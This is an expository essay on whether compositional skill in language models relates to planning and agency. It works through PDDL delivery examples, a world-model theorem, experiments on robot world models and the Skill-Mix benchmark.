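# Does Compositional Skill in Language Models Bear on Planning and Agency?

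## What compositional skill, planning and agency mean

Compositional skill is the ability to combine known skills or concepts correctly in ways that training did not include. Planning is finding a sequence of actions that leads from a given state to a given goal. Agency has several senses. In the modest sense, it is choosing and carrying out actions towards a goal over time and adjusting them to results. Researchers test large language models for all three, and some think the abilities are closely tied. He, Li and colleagues (2026) call compositional reasoning a prerequisite for general intelligence in *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*. Yu, Kaur and colleagues (2023) write in *Skill-Mix* that flexibly combining learned skills is arguably a key ability of an AI agent.

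If compositional skill, planning and agency go together, a researcher could give a model short puzzles about combining things and learn something about how it would handle a long job with real tools. If they don't, a high score on the puzzles may be weak evidence of planning ability, and a good plan on paper may be weak evidence of how the model would act if put in charge of carrying it out. The link between composition and planning could fail while the link between planning and agency holds, or the reverse. To test either link, we first need to define the terms, and we can define most of them using one small delivery job as an example.

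A truck in Paris must carry a package to London. The map has four places: Paris, Calais, Dunkirk and London. Roads join Paris to both ports, the ports to each other, and each port to London, counting the tunnel at Calais and the ferry at Dunkirk as roads. The available operations are load, drive and unload.

### Known parts, new combinations

A skill is a reusable operation or concept that a model can apply by itself, such as loading a package, inserting an item in a list, or using a metaphor. Suppose a system's training included stories of people loading packages in Paris, empty trucks driving to London, and movers unloading furniture there, but nothing about a truck taking a package from one city to the other. To get the delivery right, the system has to combine familiar parts in a way that is new to it.

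Nearly every input is new in some trivial way, so "new" needs a careful definition. *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules* (2026) uses a strict one. It composes 24 functions that transform strings of letters, and each test item has a signature that identifies the composition. An item counts as new only if its signature is absent from both stages of training, though the functions in it may have appeared elsewhere. An item with new letters but a familiar signature doesn't count. The 24 functions make almost eight million sequences of five, so there are plenty of signatures to hold back from training.

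A related property is systematicity, which means that a system able to handle some combinations of its concepts can also handle structurally related ones. *From Frege to ChatGPT* (Russin, Williams and colleagues, 2024) gives the standard example, taken from the philosopher Jerry Fodor and the psychologist Zenon Pylyshyn, that anyone who understands "John loves Mary" should also understand "Mary loves John". A system that can route a package from Paris to London but not from London to Paris lacks systematicity. Productivity is the ability to handle longer combinations than those already encountered. *A Survey on Compositional Learning of AI Models* (Sinha, Premsri and Kordjamshidi, 2024) gives the example that a model that has encountered "A and B" should be able to handle "A and B and C".

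Compositional skill has to be tested on new combinations because a speaker could handle familiar ones from memory. Russin and colleagues illustrate this with a thought experiment by the philosopher Gareth Evans, in which a language has ten names and ten predicates, and so a hundred possible sentences. One speaker knows the twenty words and the rule for joining them. Another has memorised all hundred sentences and their meanings one by one. The two are indistinguishable on those sentences. But if both learn a new name in a single sentence, only the speaker who knows the rule can understand that name with the other nine predicates.

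Memorising answers is the crudest way for a system to look compositional. A subtler way is to use a shortcut, a regularity in the training data that lets the system answer familiar cases correctly without carrying out the composed computation. If every London delivery in the data started in Paris and passed through Calais, a system could answer "via Calais" whenever the word "London" appeared, without using the truck's starting point. It would be right until a truck started in Dunkirk. Philosophers and cognitive scientists have argued since the 1980s over whether neural networks compose or only seem to.

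### Three forms of composition

Much confusion comes from the fact that "composition" covers at least three different jobs.

One kind of compositional skill is putting several features into a single output. Yu and colleagues ask a model for at most two sentences about sewing that contain a metaphor, a red herring and a modus ponens (an argument of the form "if P then Q; P; so Q"). The features have no set order, and none is computed from another. The difficulty is fitting them all into so little space. Writing a polite delivery note in French that makes clear the package is fragile is the same sort of task. Actions can combine this way too. *Learning to Compose Skills* (2017) uses the video game Pac-Man, where a player has to collect food while avoiding ghosts, and contrasts doing both at once with alternating between them.

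Composition can also mean applying one function to the result of another. In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) define a skill as the ability to infer the output of a string function f for an input x, so composing f with a second function g gives h(x) = g(f(x)). Suppose f reverses a string and g adds a "z" at the end. Then g(f(abc)) is "cbaz", while f(g(abc)) is "zcba". The order matters, and to reach "cbaz" the solver needs an intermediate result, "cba", that isn't given in the question. "How far is the package from London?" has the same structure, because the solver must find out where the package is and then look up the distance from there.

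Compositional skill also includes carrying out steps in sequence, where each operation changes a situation and the next starts from the changed version. He and colleagues use list tasks, such as starting with [1, 2, 3], inserting 4 at position 2, deleting position 0, and inserting 5 at position 1. Counting positions from zero, the list becomes [1, 2, 4, 3], then [2, 4, 3], then [2, 5, 4, 3], and an error at any step can make every later result wrong. They draw such tasks as graphs, with arrows from each operation to whatever needs its output. This list task is a chain, while other tasks branch and merge. If the package comes from Paris and its customs papers from Dunkirk, and both must be in Calais before the crossing, then the crossing depends on two separate series of steps.

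Nested functions and sequential steps overlap, since any step is a function from one situation to the next. *Can Language Models Compose Skills In-Context?* (2025), for example, writes a composite task as a number of functions applied in turn. Combining features in one output is less closely related to either. *Do Large Language Models Have Compositional Ability?* (2024) makes a similar distinction between composite tasks whose parts are separable and those that need sequential reasoning. Real instructions mix these forms and add conditions. *Benchmarking Complex Instruction-Following with Multiple Constraints Composition* (2024) uses the label And for demands that hold all at once, Chain for tasks in succession, and Selection for cases where a condition decides which branch to follow ("if the tunnel is shut, take the ferry"). Any of these can be nested inside another.

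The instruction in the list task names every operation and its place in the order, so the solver only has to carry them out. "Load the package, drive to Calais, drive to London, unload" is the same kind of instruction, but "Get the package to London" leaves the solver to find the sequence.

### States, actions, goals and plans

Planning is finding the sequence of actions, and researchers have a standard way of writing such problems down. A state is a set of facts that describes the situation at one moment, such as "the truck is in Paris" and "the package is in Paris". An action has preconditions, which must be true before it can happen, and effects, which are the facts it changes. A goal is a condition that the final state must meet.

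The usual notation is the Planning Domain Definition Language, or PDDL, which Drew McDermott and colleagues created in 1998, mainly to make a planning competition possible. As Stein, Hodel and colleagues (2025), in *Improved Generalized Planning with LLMs through Strategy Refinement and Reflection*, explain, a planning task in PDDL has two parts. The domain holds what is common to all problems of a type, namely the kinds of fact and the actions. The problem holds the particulars: which objects exist, how things stand at the start, and the goal. Here is the drive action from a domain for the delivery, followed by the main lines of the problem:

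```
(:action drive
  :parameters (?t - truck ?a - place ?b - place)
  :precondition (and (at ?t ?a) (road ?a ?b))
  :effect (and (at ?t ?b) (not (at ?t ?a))))

(:init (at truck1 paris) (at package1 paris)
       (road paris calais) (road paris dunkirk)
       (road calais dunkirk)
       (road calais london) (road dunkirk london))
       ; plus the same roads in reverse
(:goal (at package1 london))
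```

Names with a question mark are placeholders. A truck can drive from its current place to another if a road leads there; afterwards it is at the new place and no longer at the old one. Loading requires the truck and the package to be in the same place, and moves the package from that place into the truck. Unloading moves the package from the truck to the place where the truck is.

*Provably Complete Generalized Planning with LLMs* (2026) gives the exact condition for success. A plan π is a list of actions, and γ(S₀, π) is the state that results from running π from the starting state S₀. If some action's preconditions are false when its turn comes, γ(S₀, π) is undefined. The plan solves the problem if and only if γ(S₀, π) is defined and satisfies the goal G. For example, loading the package in Paris, driving to Calais, driving to London and unloading it there succeeds. Driving straight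 from Paris to London fails because the map has no direct road, so γ is undefined. Driving to Calais and stopping there is allowed, but it fails because the package isn't in London. A program can check these conditions, and the result depends only on the plan, so a correct plan passes whether it was guessed, memorised or found by careful search.

With four places and one package, there are only twenty possible arrangements, because the truck can be in any of four places and the package can be in any of those four or in the truck. With ten packages and no limit on what the truck can hold, there are about 39 million, although the file is only a few lines longer. *Language Models For Generalised PDDL Planning* (2025) makes the general point that a PDDL description can be exponentially smaller than the set of transitions it encodes. One response is a generalized plan, which is Stein and colleagues'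 term for a program with loops and branches meant to produce a plan for any problem in the domain, however many packages there are.

Stein and colleagues also say that the domain defines the world model. In the wider sense, a world model is information in a system that can be used to predict the effects of the system's actions. In PDDL, the planner gets this information from a file. A person planning a drive to London has it from experience, and a language model given only a request in plain English would have to get it from its training or from the conversation.

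Goals can also be composed. A PDDL goal is often a conjunction, a list of facts that must all hold at the end. The course page *Logistics Planning in PDDL* gives an example in which two packages start at a London airport and must end at two different addresses in Paris, while the plane and the truck may finish anywhere. A composed goal is built from simpler goals, to be reached in order or as alternatives. "Clear customs in Calais, then deliver in London" has two sub-goals in order, and "deliver to the London depot or the Dunkirk depot" offers alternatives. Goal depth is the number of sub-goals that must be reached in order, so the customs example has depth two. The four actions in the original plan don't add to the depth, because the goal requires only that the package end up in London.

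Outside this formal setting, people use "planning" more loosely. For example, *Primitives and Paths* (2026) describes work by Qin and colleagues that divides mathematical problem solving into planning, execution and verification. Planning in that work is closer to choosing an approach before doing the algebra, and it involves no formal preconditions.

### How language models learn

None of this notation is built into a language model. The first stage of training, called pretraining, uses text that developers have cut into tokens (words or pieces of words). A neural network, today usually a transformer, takes in a sequence of tokens and computes a probability for each possible next one. As Russin and colleagues describe, the designers do not specify what the network should look for in the text; training repeatedly adjusts its numerical weights to improve its predictions. Reinforcement learning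 after pretraining uses the model's own attempts. The model produces several answers to a task, a program scores them, and training makes the successful ones more likely. The score that He and colleagues use is the simplest possible, depending only on whether the final answer is right. Many models also write out intermediate steps before their answer, which is called chain of thought. Since everything the model has written so far becomes part of its input, it can use a line such as "the package is in Paris" when it works out the distance. Such a text, as He and colleagues treat it, is the task's graph laid out in a line, with each step after the steps it depends on.

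### Carrying the plan out

A language model by itself turns text into text, so it can only write a plan for the package. To act, it needs a harness, which is the software around a model that manages its memory, tools and repeated calls. *Language Model Harnesses can be Compositional Generalizers* (Zhang, Chakraborty and Khattab, 2026) describes a common design called "trajectory-as-a-prompt", in which the harness gives the model the entire history of actions and results each time it chooses the next action. Other designs keep long material in a file and show the model only slices, or pass pieces of the job to separate model calls that each start with a clean input.

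Say the truck has reached Calais with the package aboard and the model's next output is "drive to London". The harness passes the command on, and the reply comes back that the tunnel is closed. The fact "a road leads from Calais to London" has become false, so the rest of the old plan is inapplicable. What remains is a new planning problem with the same goal and a different starting state, and it has a solution: drive to Dunkirk, drive to London, unload. A system that notices the failure, finds this repair and carries it through has agency in the modest sense above. A planner that printed four correct lines in Paris and then switched off does not, however good the lines were. (Philosophers often ask for more than this, for instance that the goals be the system's own.)

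Being able to find the repair is also different from using it. A system might give the Dunkirk route correctly whenever someone asks for it directly, but when it finds the tunnel closed, report the closure and leave the truck parked in Calais. This system can plan but lacks goal-directedness, which is how far a system uses its abilities towards the goal it was given.

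## The argument from recombining concepts to planning for new goals

A system that finds the Dunkirk route and leaves the truck parked has a plan and doesn't use it. A weaker system might have no plan to use, because nothing in its training resembled that delivery. The case for treating compositional skill as a route to general intelligence starts from goals of this kind, which a system meets for the first time when it has to reach them. Written out, the case has three premises and a conclusion:

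1. A system can meet far more goals than any training data can include.
2. It can reach a new goal only by recombining skills and concepts it already has.
3. General intelligence includes the ability to reach new goals.
4. Therefore each gain in compositional skill is a step towards general intelligence.

Researchers tend to assert only parts of this argument. He et al. come closest to the whole. They argue that a model has to compose familiar skills because nobody can train it on every maths problem, program or sequence of tool calls it may face, and they therefore call compositional reasoning a prerequisite for general intelligence. Yu et al. make the narrower claim that flexible combination is a key ability of an AI agent. The cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky makes a bolder claim in Scientific American's *New Training Method Helps AI Generalize like People Do*, calling the ability to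 get from knowing the parts to dealing with the whole "the most important definition of intelligence".

Smolensky was commenting on a 2023 experiment by Brenden Lake and colleagues. They trained a small transformer on a made-up language in which "dax" stood for a red dot and "fep" tripled whatever it was paired with, then tested it on new phrases. At its best the network got every answer right, against about 81 percent for human participants and 58 percent for GPT-4, a leading model at the time. That is a clear gain in compositional skill, but the experts the magazine spoke to were unenthusiastic about the conclusion in line 4, and all of them distinguished this limited generalization from general intelligence. Armando Solar-Lezama, a computer scientist at MIT, conceded that one could call it "a very, very, very small step in that direction". Ruslan Salakhutdinov of Carnegie Mellon pointed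 out that the method did not handle forms of generalization the network had not practised, and the network failed on longer sequences and on words it had not been taught.

There is also a gap in the logic, because having more of a prerequisite doesn't necessarily bring you nearer the goal. The truck needs fuel to reach London, but once it has enough, adding more doesn't help, and without a driver it stays in Paris even with a full tank. To get from "prerequisite" to "step towards", the argument also has to assume that current systems lack enough compositional skill, and that they already have the other things they need or will gain them along with it.

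### Counting goals and combining parts

The first premise is the easiest to defend. If sub-goals can repeat, 20 possible sub-goals give 20⁵, or 3.2 million, ordered sequences of five and about ten trillion sequences of ten. The number of possible sets of skills grows in a similar way. Yu and colleagues note that 1,000 skills can form more than ten billion different sets of four. A system that stored one answer per goal would quickly run out of training data.

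But the count is a poor measure of how hard the goals are. If the 20 sub-goals are depots to visit, a system can handle all 3.2 million sequences by repeatedly reading the next depot on the list and driving there. It needs only the 20 destinations and a way to keep its place. This is an undemanding kind of composition, because visiting one depot doesn't affect how to visit the next. Now suppose the truck must clear customs in Calais with papers that are in a Paris office. A driver who handles only the next item on the list will arrive in Calais without them. The right first step depends on a later requirement, and we can't tell from the number of possible sequences which goals are like this.

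On one reading, the claim that a new goal requires recombination is true by definition, because every plan in the notation of states and actions is a sequence of known actions, and whoever reaches the goal has combined them somehow. The more interesting reading is that the system must be able to select the right combination itself. This claim has exceptions, one of which is luck. On a finite map where every place is reachable from every other, a truck that turned at random at each junction would eventually visit any five depots in any order without knowing the map, given unlimited time and fuel. So compositional skill is valuable partly because mistakes can put a goal out of reach when there are deadlines, limited fuel or moves that can't be undone.

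Another exception is that something other than the network may do the combining. Zhang and colleagues trained a language model inside a harness that let it divide a long document among fresh model calls, so each call received a familiar kind of input even when the whole task was new. After training only on short tasks, the combined system could handle versions 2 to 64 times longer, while the same model trained without the harness improved less. In one test, the training documents had at most 64,000 tokens and the test documents had between two and four million. This is good evidence that the neural network doesn't have to generalize over the whole task by itself. But it doesn't show that a system can do without composition, since the model still had to learn a way of dividing the work that carried over to longer documents.

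Recombining known operations also isn't always enough. If both crossings close and the only way over is to put the truck on a train, a system with no operation for loading trains must learn one, because it can't solve the problem by rearranging load, drive and unload. Even a system that has every skill it needs may still fail, since He and colleagues found that training on separate skills does not reliably carry over to tasks that combine them.

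In *Putting Thoughts to Work*, the philosopher Elisabeth Camp (2009) gives a reason why recombination should matter for planning in particular. She holds that a conceptual thinker must be able to recombine its representations, and to do so independently of whatever is stimulating it at the moment. Consider a delivery robot that can represent "package in Paris" and "package in London", but only while its camera is pointed at a package in that city. The robot meets the first condition, because its representations combine systematically, but not the second. If its goal is to get a package from Paris to London, it can't represent that goal while the package is still in Paris. It can't represent the intermediate stages of the plan either, because none of them exists when planning starts. A thinker that can recombine representations independently of present stimuli can consider states of the world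 that don't exist yet.

Camp's argument supports a link from composition to planning only if the system can also represent things without a present stimulus. The robot with the camera could get full marks on a test of systematicity and still be unable to entertain a goal. A language model seems to meet the condition easily, since it can write about a package in London when no package is nearby. But it does so in response to a prompt, and whether a prompt counts as a present stimulus is open to dispute. To choose a route, a planner has to represent the package in London and also know what its own actions would do.

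### What competence at composed goals implies

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves a theorem about that knowledge. The paper describes an environment by finite sets of states and actions, and the probability P that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state. On the original delivery map, every P was 0 or 1. If the Dunkirk ferry sometimes turned back, an attempt to cross would put the truck in London with probability P and otherwise leave it in Dunkirk. The paper defines a world model as a set of estimates of all these probabilities, with a limit on how wrong each can be.

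The theorem concerns composed goals. Each part of a goal is a set of desired states or actions that the agent must reach now, at the next step, or eventually. For example, a maintenance robot might have to either repair a machine, which takes a fixed series of steps, or find an engineer and report the fault. When a goal has alternatives like these, its depth n is the length of the longest one.

An agent here is a policy, a rule that takes the history so far and a goal and returns the next action. Richens and colleagues measure its competence by a failure rate δ. For every goal of depth up to n, the agent's chance of success must be at least (1 − δ) times the best chance any policy could have. If the best possible driver would make a delivery 60 percent of the time and δ is 0.1, the agent must make it at least 54 percent of the time. Because the measure compares the agent with the best possible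 policy, it doesn't penalize the agent for conditions that would limit any driver, such as bad weather.

They prove that the policy of any such agent, for n greater than 1, determines an estimate P̂ of each transition probability with

|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

For P = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, the error bound is about 0.24 when n = 11 and about 0.07 when n = 101. An agent that falls much further short of the best can still reveal an accurate model if its goals are deep enough. With δ = 0.9, a bound of 0.07 requires n = 901. The bound is less informative for rare events. If an accident happens on one crossing in a thousand, the bound at n = 101 and δ = 0.1 is nearly 0.005, almost five times the probability itself, so an agent could meet this standard even if its model gave accidents zero probability.

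The proof offers the agent either-or choices. For example, the agent is told to attempt the ferry ten times, returning to Dunkirk whenever it gets across. With its first action, it must choose between two outcomes, say by sounding the horn for "the truck crosses at most r times" or flashing its lights for "the truck crosses more than r times". It succeeds if the outcome matches its choice. It can't change the ferry's odds, so the best it can do is choose the likelier outcome.

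"More than r" is nearly certain for any decent ferry when r is 0, and "at most r" is certain when r is 10, so a competent agent switches from lights to horn somewhere in between. If the ferry succeeds 70 percent of the time, the chance of more than six crossings is about 0.65 and the chance of more than seven is about 0.38, so the best agent switches at r = 7. An observer who knows nothing about the ferry can repeat the question for each r, note where the agent switches, and infer that P is roughly between 0.64 and 0.74. With a hundred attempts, the range narrows to about one percentage point. An agent with δ above zero may switch somewhat early or late, which is why the permitted error grows with δ. By asking about every state, action and outcome, the observer recovers the whole model from the agent's choices alone.

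In these questions, depth comes mostly from repeating one uncertain action, so n works much like a sample size. The proof relies on choices the agent must make before it can see the outcome, not on skill at long and varied sequences of steps. Richens and colleagues also note that a small selection of n composed goals is enough for the proof, although the theorem as stated requires competence at all goals up to depth n.

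The result does not hold for agents with only immediate goals. An agent that is only ever asked to be in a certain place at the next step needs to know which action is most likely to get it there, but not how likely. It should choose the first of two actions whether their chances of success are 0.9 and 0.8 or 0.2 and 0.1. Richens and colleagues construct a single policy that is optimal whatever the value of P, which proves that even a perfect agent of this kind need not reveal anything about the probabilities.

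The assumptions are strict. The environment must be finite and fully observable, its probabilities must not change over time, every state must be reachable from every other, and the policy must be deterministic. Real agents can also break the competence condition by doing well at most goals but failing completely at a few, and a single complete failure makes the bound uninformative. Richens and colleagues tested this case on a randomly generated environment with 20 states and five actions. Their agent failed completely at some goals at every depth they tried, yet the average error in the recovered model still fell roughly in proportion to 1/√n. This is reassuring, although the environment was very small.

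*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes two of the restrictions by extending the theorem to agents that can't observe the full state and agents that choose partly at random. For random choices, the failure rate must be below one half. In the ferry example, an agent could ignore the question and toss a coin between horn and lights. It would succeed half the time, which is at least half the best possible rate, so it would satisfy δ = 0.5 and reveal nothing. Below that threshold, the agent has to favour the more likely side, and an observer can detect this preference. The estimate is less precise than in the original theorem. At depth 201, with P = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, Cifuentes's formula gives an error of at most about 0.08, compared with 0.05 from the original.

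Cifuentes also proves a stronger version of the result, which covers less versatile agents. It requires competence only at goals with two alternatives each, whereas the question about ten crossings, written out as alternatives, lists 1,024 possible sequences of success and failure. The number of goals the stronger version relies on also grows far more slowly with depth.

The argument from composition to general intelligence tries to infer competence at new goals from skill at combining parts. The theorem doesn't support that inference, because it starts from competence at composed goals, however the agent acquired it, and derives a world model. If a model with high compositional skill is poor at composed goals in some environment, the theorem doesn't apply to it there. The theorem does add another prerequisite to the argument, which is that a system that reliably reaches deep goals must have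 information about the effects of its actions. A test of combining metaphors with syllogisms doesn't check for that.

Richens and colleagues suggest that an agent trained on a modest set of composed goals might still acquire knowledge it could use for goals it was never trained on, because an accurate world model is in principle enough to work out a good policy for any well-defined goal. However, something would still have to work out that policy from the model.

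The theorem also doesn't establish that the agent plans. According to the paper, the proof shows that a world model exists in the policy, "not its specific use". The agent could be a table that lists the right first action for every history and every goal. An observer could put the either-or questions to the table, note where the answers switch, and recover the ferry's odds, yet the table never predicts or compares anything. It resembles the speaker in Evans's thought experiment who has memorised all hundred sentences. The number of possible goals makes such a table absurdly large, but the theorem doesn't exclude it. The result is still informative, because the observer recovers the ferry's true odds, which a random agent's choices could not contain. Older theorems in decision theory, by contrast, allow one to assign beliefs and preferences even to an agent that acts at random.

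People also expect general intelligence to include more than pursuing new goals. A system that can reach any goal on the delivery map might still fail when the map changes. Richens and colleagues compare their result with earlier work by two of them on agents that adapt to changed environments, and conclude that adapting takes strictly more knowledge than pursuing new goals in a fixed environment. Suppose the harbour's warning light and the ferry's cancellations always occur together. A planner needs to know only that to plan deliveries, but if somebody replaces the light, it also needs to know which of the two depends on the other. So even a full solution to the problem of new goals would leave unexplained part of general intelligence, the subject of the third premise.

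### Acting without a model

In *Intelligence Without Representation*, the roboticist Rodney Brooks (1991) argued that intelligent behaviour mostly doesn't need representations. He built robots from many activities that run in parallel, each connected directly to the world through perception and action, rather than from separate units that pass descriptions of the world to one another. One activity might steer away from obstacles while another heads for open space. The robot has no central planner and no stored map, since it can look at the world itself. Brooks reported that a series of mobile robots built this way worked without supervision in ordinary offices.

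If this approach extended to all intelligence, being intelligent would not require composing concepts, and Camp's condition would describe only one way of being intelligent. Brooks's claim seems to have been more limited. A historical review, also called *Intelligence without Representation*, quotes his later complaint that critics took him to advocate "absolutely no representation". In the original paper, he calls representation the wrong unit of abstraction for the bulkiest parts of intelligent systems, so other parts could still use it. *Brooks*, a set of teaching notes from the University at Buffalo, argues that memory, reasoning and learning by being told all require concepts, and therefore representations.

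A robot that senses its surroundings as it goes can avoid a closed road without having predicted the closure. This approach doesn't work for the ferry question, because the robot must commit to a choice before the ten crossings happen and so can't observe them. Brooks's office robots had standing activities and did not have to accept arbitrary composed goals, so the theorem doesn't apply to them, much as it doesn't apply to agents with immediate goals. The two positions conflict only if someone claims that a purely reactive robot could also choose well between long, uncertain courses of action.

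Richens and colleagues present their result as proof that there is no "model-free" path to general agents. Model-free training, in which nobody builds or trains a separate predictor of the environment, can still produce a competent agent, but the theorem implies that the agent's policy contains the predictive information anyway. Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, similarly says that learning a policy need not involve explicit world modelling, but that good decisions often require the policy to capture the environment's dynamics implicitly. Zhu adds that language models could pick up such knowledge from ordinary text. A passage about a closed tunnel may continue with what the driver did or with what happened as a result, so training a network to predict the next word trains it to predict both actions and their results.

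### Familiar states and actions in new combinations

If reaching new goals takes a world model, that model has to work in situations that the old goals never produced. Nam, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) tested this in *AnyGoal* with networks that predict how a simulated scene changes after an action. They built eight variants of four standard tasks by changing the goals. In Push-T, for example, an agent pushes a block into a target position, and in the variant Avoid-T it must move without touching the block. They checked statistically that each position, angle and action in the variants also occurred in the training data; only the combinations were rare.

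They trained every network only on expert behaviour in the original task. A planning program then used the network to simulate hundreds of candidate action sequences, kept the best, and refined them. Five networks worked from images. Three others received the true positions of the objects, so any failure would have to come from predicting motion rather than misreading an image. The table gives the percentage of episodes in which planning succeeded for three of the image-based networks and one given the positions.

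| Task | LeWorldModel (images) | Sensorimotor WM (images) | DINO-WM (images) | AdaLN predictor (true positions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push-T (training task) | 84.7 | 84.7 | 74.0 | 92.7 |
| Avoid-T | 27.3 | 85.3 | 11.3 | 100.0 |
| Stack-T | 46.0 | 32.0 | 40.7 | 70.7 |
| Insert-Peg (training task) | 26.7 | 70.0 | 35.3 | 74.0 |
| Avoid-Peg | 28.0 | 74.0 | 37.3 | 92.0 |
| Extract-Peg | 6.0 | 24.0 | 11.3 | 16.7 |

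LeWorldModel's fall from 84.7 to 27.3 percent is surprising because Avoid-T looks like the easier task. Nam and colleagues trace failures of this kind to a shortcut. In the training data, an agent far from the block nearly always moved towards it, so a network could be quite accurate by predicting an approach regardless of the input action. To test for this, they kept the scene fixed, varied the action, and measured how much the network's internal prediction changed. It changed less in regions where the experts had nearly always done the same thing. They add that low sensitivity doesn't by itself make a prediction wrong, so this result supports the shortcut explanation but doesn't prove it.

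The networks that received true positions did well when the agent only had to move through free space, but often did badly when objects had to touch. The AdaLN predictor succeeded in every Avoid-T episode but in only 16.7 percent of Extract-Peg episodes, compared with 74 percent on the training task. Some of that drop may come from the task itself, since pulling a peg out could be harder than putting it in. But prediction errors also rose in the variants with contact, often by a factor of ten to a thousand.

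Contact matters because it limits how a learner can recombine what it knows. In free space, "move left" has the same effect wherever the block is, so a learner can pick up the action's effect and the block's position separately and combine them in pairings it has never seen. When the agent is pressing against the block, the result depends on the exact position of both, and knowing each separately isn't enough to predict it. The drive action in the delivery domain is an ideal example of an action whose parts can be learned separately. Its definition mentions only the truck and the road, so it works the same wherever the packages are. A network has to discover this independence, which the person who wrote the domain file built in.

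According to Nam and colleagues, the harder cases would become manageable if each feature of the next state depended on only a few features of the present one, and the training data covered those few thoroughly. Every local calculation would then be familiar even if the full situation was new. They offer this as a sufficient condition and don't claim that networks will find such local rules from expert behaviour alone.

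Better prediction did not always mean better planning, either. In a navigation task called TwoRoom, the image-based network DriftWorld predicted the variant about a hundred times more accurately than the training task, but its planning success fell from 90 to 73.3 percent. The planner measures progress toward the goal using the distances between situations in the network's representation. Nam and colleagues suggest that these distances can be misleading even when the network predicts well.

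These are small simulated worlds, and none of the networks is a language model, so the percentages don't transfer. The results still support the idea that composition is needed, since they suggest that a world model good enough for familiar goals may fail on new ones unless it can recombine what it knows. They give much less support to the idea that each gain in compositional skill is a step forward. Sensorimotor WM, whose training included working out which action had led from one scene to the next, kept its full success rate on Avoid-T but lost more than half of it on Stack-T. Someone who had measured its compositional skill on the free-space task would have expected it to stack well.

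## Measuring whether models combine skills in new ways

Nam and colleagues could tell which combinations were rare in their training data because they had the data. Outsiders can't do the same for GPT-4, since OpenAI has not published its training text. Even with the text, it would be hard to search billions of passages for one that combines a metaphor with a loaded question in a story about beekeeping. So researchers use probability to estimate how many combinations of skills a body of text is likely to contain, and compare that with how many a model can handle.

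### Why larger models might combine more skills

*A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models* (Arora and Goyal, 2023) uses a simplified model of language in which an unknown process draws k skills at random from a long list and turns them into a passage that a reader can understand only by using all k. The paper's example is a sentence by the computer scientist Terry Winograd: "The city councilmen refused the demonstrators a permit because they feared violence." To work out who "they" are, a reader must resolve a pronoun, follow the "because", and know something about councils and demonstrations. Other passages will combine pronoun resolution with different skills.

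A multiple-choice question, such as "Who feared violence?", tests whether a model understands the passage. The model's competence at a skill is its success rate on passages that need that skill, and its competence at a pair of skills is its success rate on passages that need both.

Arora and Goyal then borrow a scaling law, a regularity that researchers found by experiment. A model's loss measures how badly it predicts the next word in text it hasn't trained on. One version of the law puts the loss at

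1.61 + 406.4 / N^0.34 + 410.7 / D^0.28

where N is the number of adjustable weights in the network and D is the number of training tokens. The 1.61 is there because no reader can know exactly what a writer will say next. The other two terms are the model's own shortfall, and they roughly halve when N and D both grow tenfold. Arora and Goyal assume that mistakes on the comprehension questions shrink in proportion to this shortfall.

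Suppose a model makes mistakes on 10 percent of passages, and a tenfold scale-up cuts this to 5 percent. If we join the passages at random, two by two, and count a double passage as faulty when either half contains a mistake, the larger model fails on about 10 percent of double passages, which is the smaller model's error rate on single ones. If each passage draws on k skills, a double passage draws on 2k, which we can treat as k random pairs. The larger model's error rate therefore guarantees the same competence on pairs of skills as the smaller model's does on single skills. Another tenfold scale-up extends the guarantee to sets of four.

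The mistakes might be concentrated in particular skills. Arora and Goyal prove that this can't happen to many skills at once, because skills are spread over passages at random. The guarantee therefore covers most skills or pairs of skills, but not all.

They illustrate the result with a list of 10,000 skills and a model that becomes competent at single skills after training on 10 billion tokens. After three tenfold increases, to 10 trillion tokens, a model should be competent at most sets of eight skills. There are more than 10²⁷ such sets, so the model can't have seen most of them.

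Much of this conclusion is already in the assumptions. The scaling law describes loss on new text, and if new text consists of random combinations of skills, a model with low loss must be handling combinations it hasn't seen. The argument doesn't explain how the network does this. It also assumes that skills mix at random. If legal reasoning nearly always appears beside legal vocabulary, a model could have low loss and still fail on legal reasoning in a limerick. Arora and Goyal limit their guarantee to passages from the same distribution as the training data, and they accept that models may never learn many combinations.

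### How Skill-Mix works

Yu and colleagues, including Arora and Goyal, built Skill-Mix to test the idea on real models. They chose 101 skills from areas such as logic, rhetoric, literature and everyday physics. Each skill has a Wikipedia entry or listing, so it should have appeared in any large model's training data. They left out skills so common that they might appear in a model's text by accident, and skills that combine poorly with others, such as situational irony. They also chose 100 topics that are uncommon but not obscure, such as beekeeping and the Ottoman Empire.

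For each task, the evaluators draw k skills and one topic at random. The prompt defines each skill and gives an example of it, and the model has to write at most k − 1 sentences on the topic that illustrate all k skills. The model can then improve its answer. A grader, which is also a language model, awards one point for each skill and one each for staying on topic, making sense and staying within the length limit, so a perfect text earns k + 3 points. The grader marks each text three times, and the majority verdict decides each point. The model writes three texts for each task, and only the best one counts.

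In one example, GPT-4 had to use four skills in three sentences about duelling, and it wrote as a boastful duellist. He calls the fight a dance with steel (metaphor) and says his victory is as certain as a falling object (everyday physics). He reasons that he must be nimble because most duellists of his reputation are (a statistical syllogism, which argues from what is mostly true to a particular case). He says only uneven ground could defeat him (self-serving bias). GPT-4 first wrote four sentences and corrected this when asked to check. When Yu and colleagues tried the task themselves with four skills, they needed more than seven minutes per question on average.

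Random drawing makes it difficult to prepare for the test by memorising answers. The number of ways to choose five skills from 101 is

(101 × 100 × 99 × 98 × 97) / 120 = 79,208,745

and the choice of topic raises the number of possible tasks to nearly eight billion.

With GPT-4 as grader, GPT-4 earned full marks on 36 percent of tasks with five skills and 29 percent of tasks with six. Yu and colleagues then made the test stricter by giving no point for a skill that the text mentioned by name and by excluding 17 skills that appear in at least 5 percent of ordinary passages. GPT-4's rates fell to 12 percent and 8 percent. GPT-3.5, an earlier OpenAI model, earned full marks on 4 percent of tasks with three skills and on none with four.

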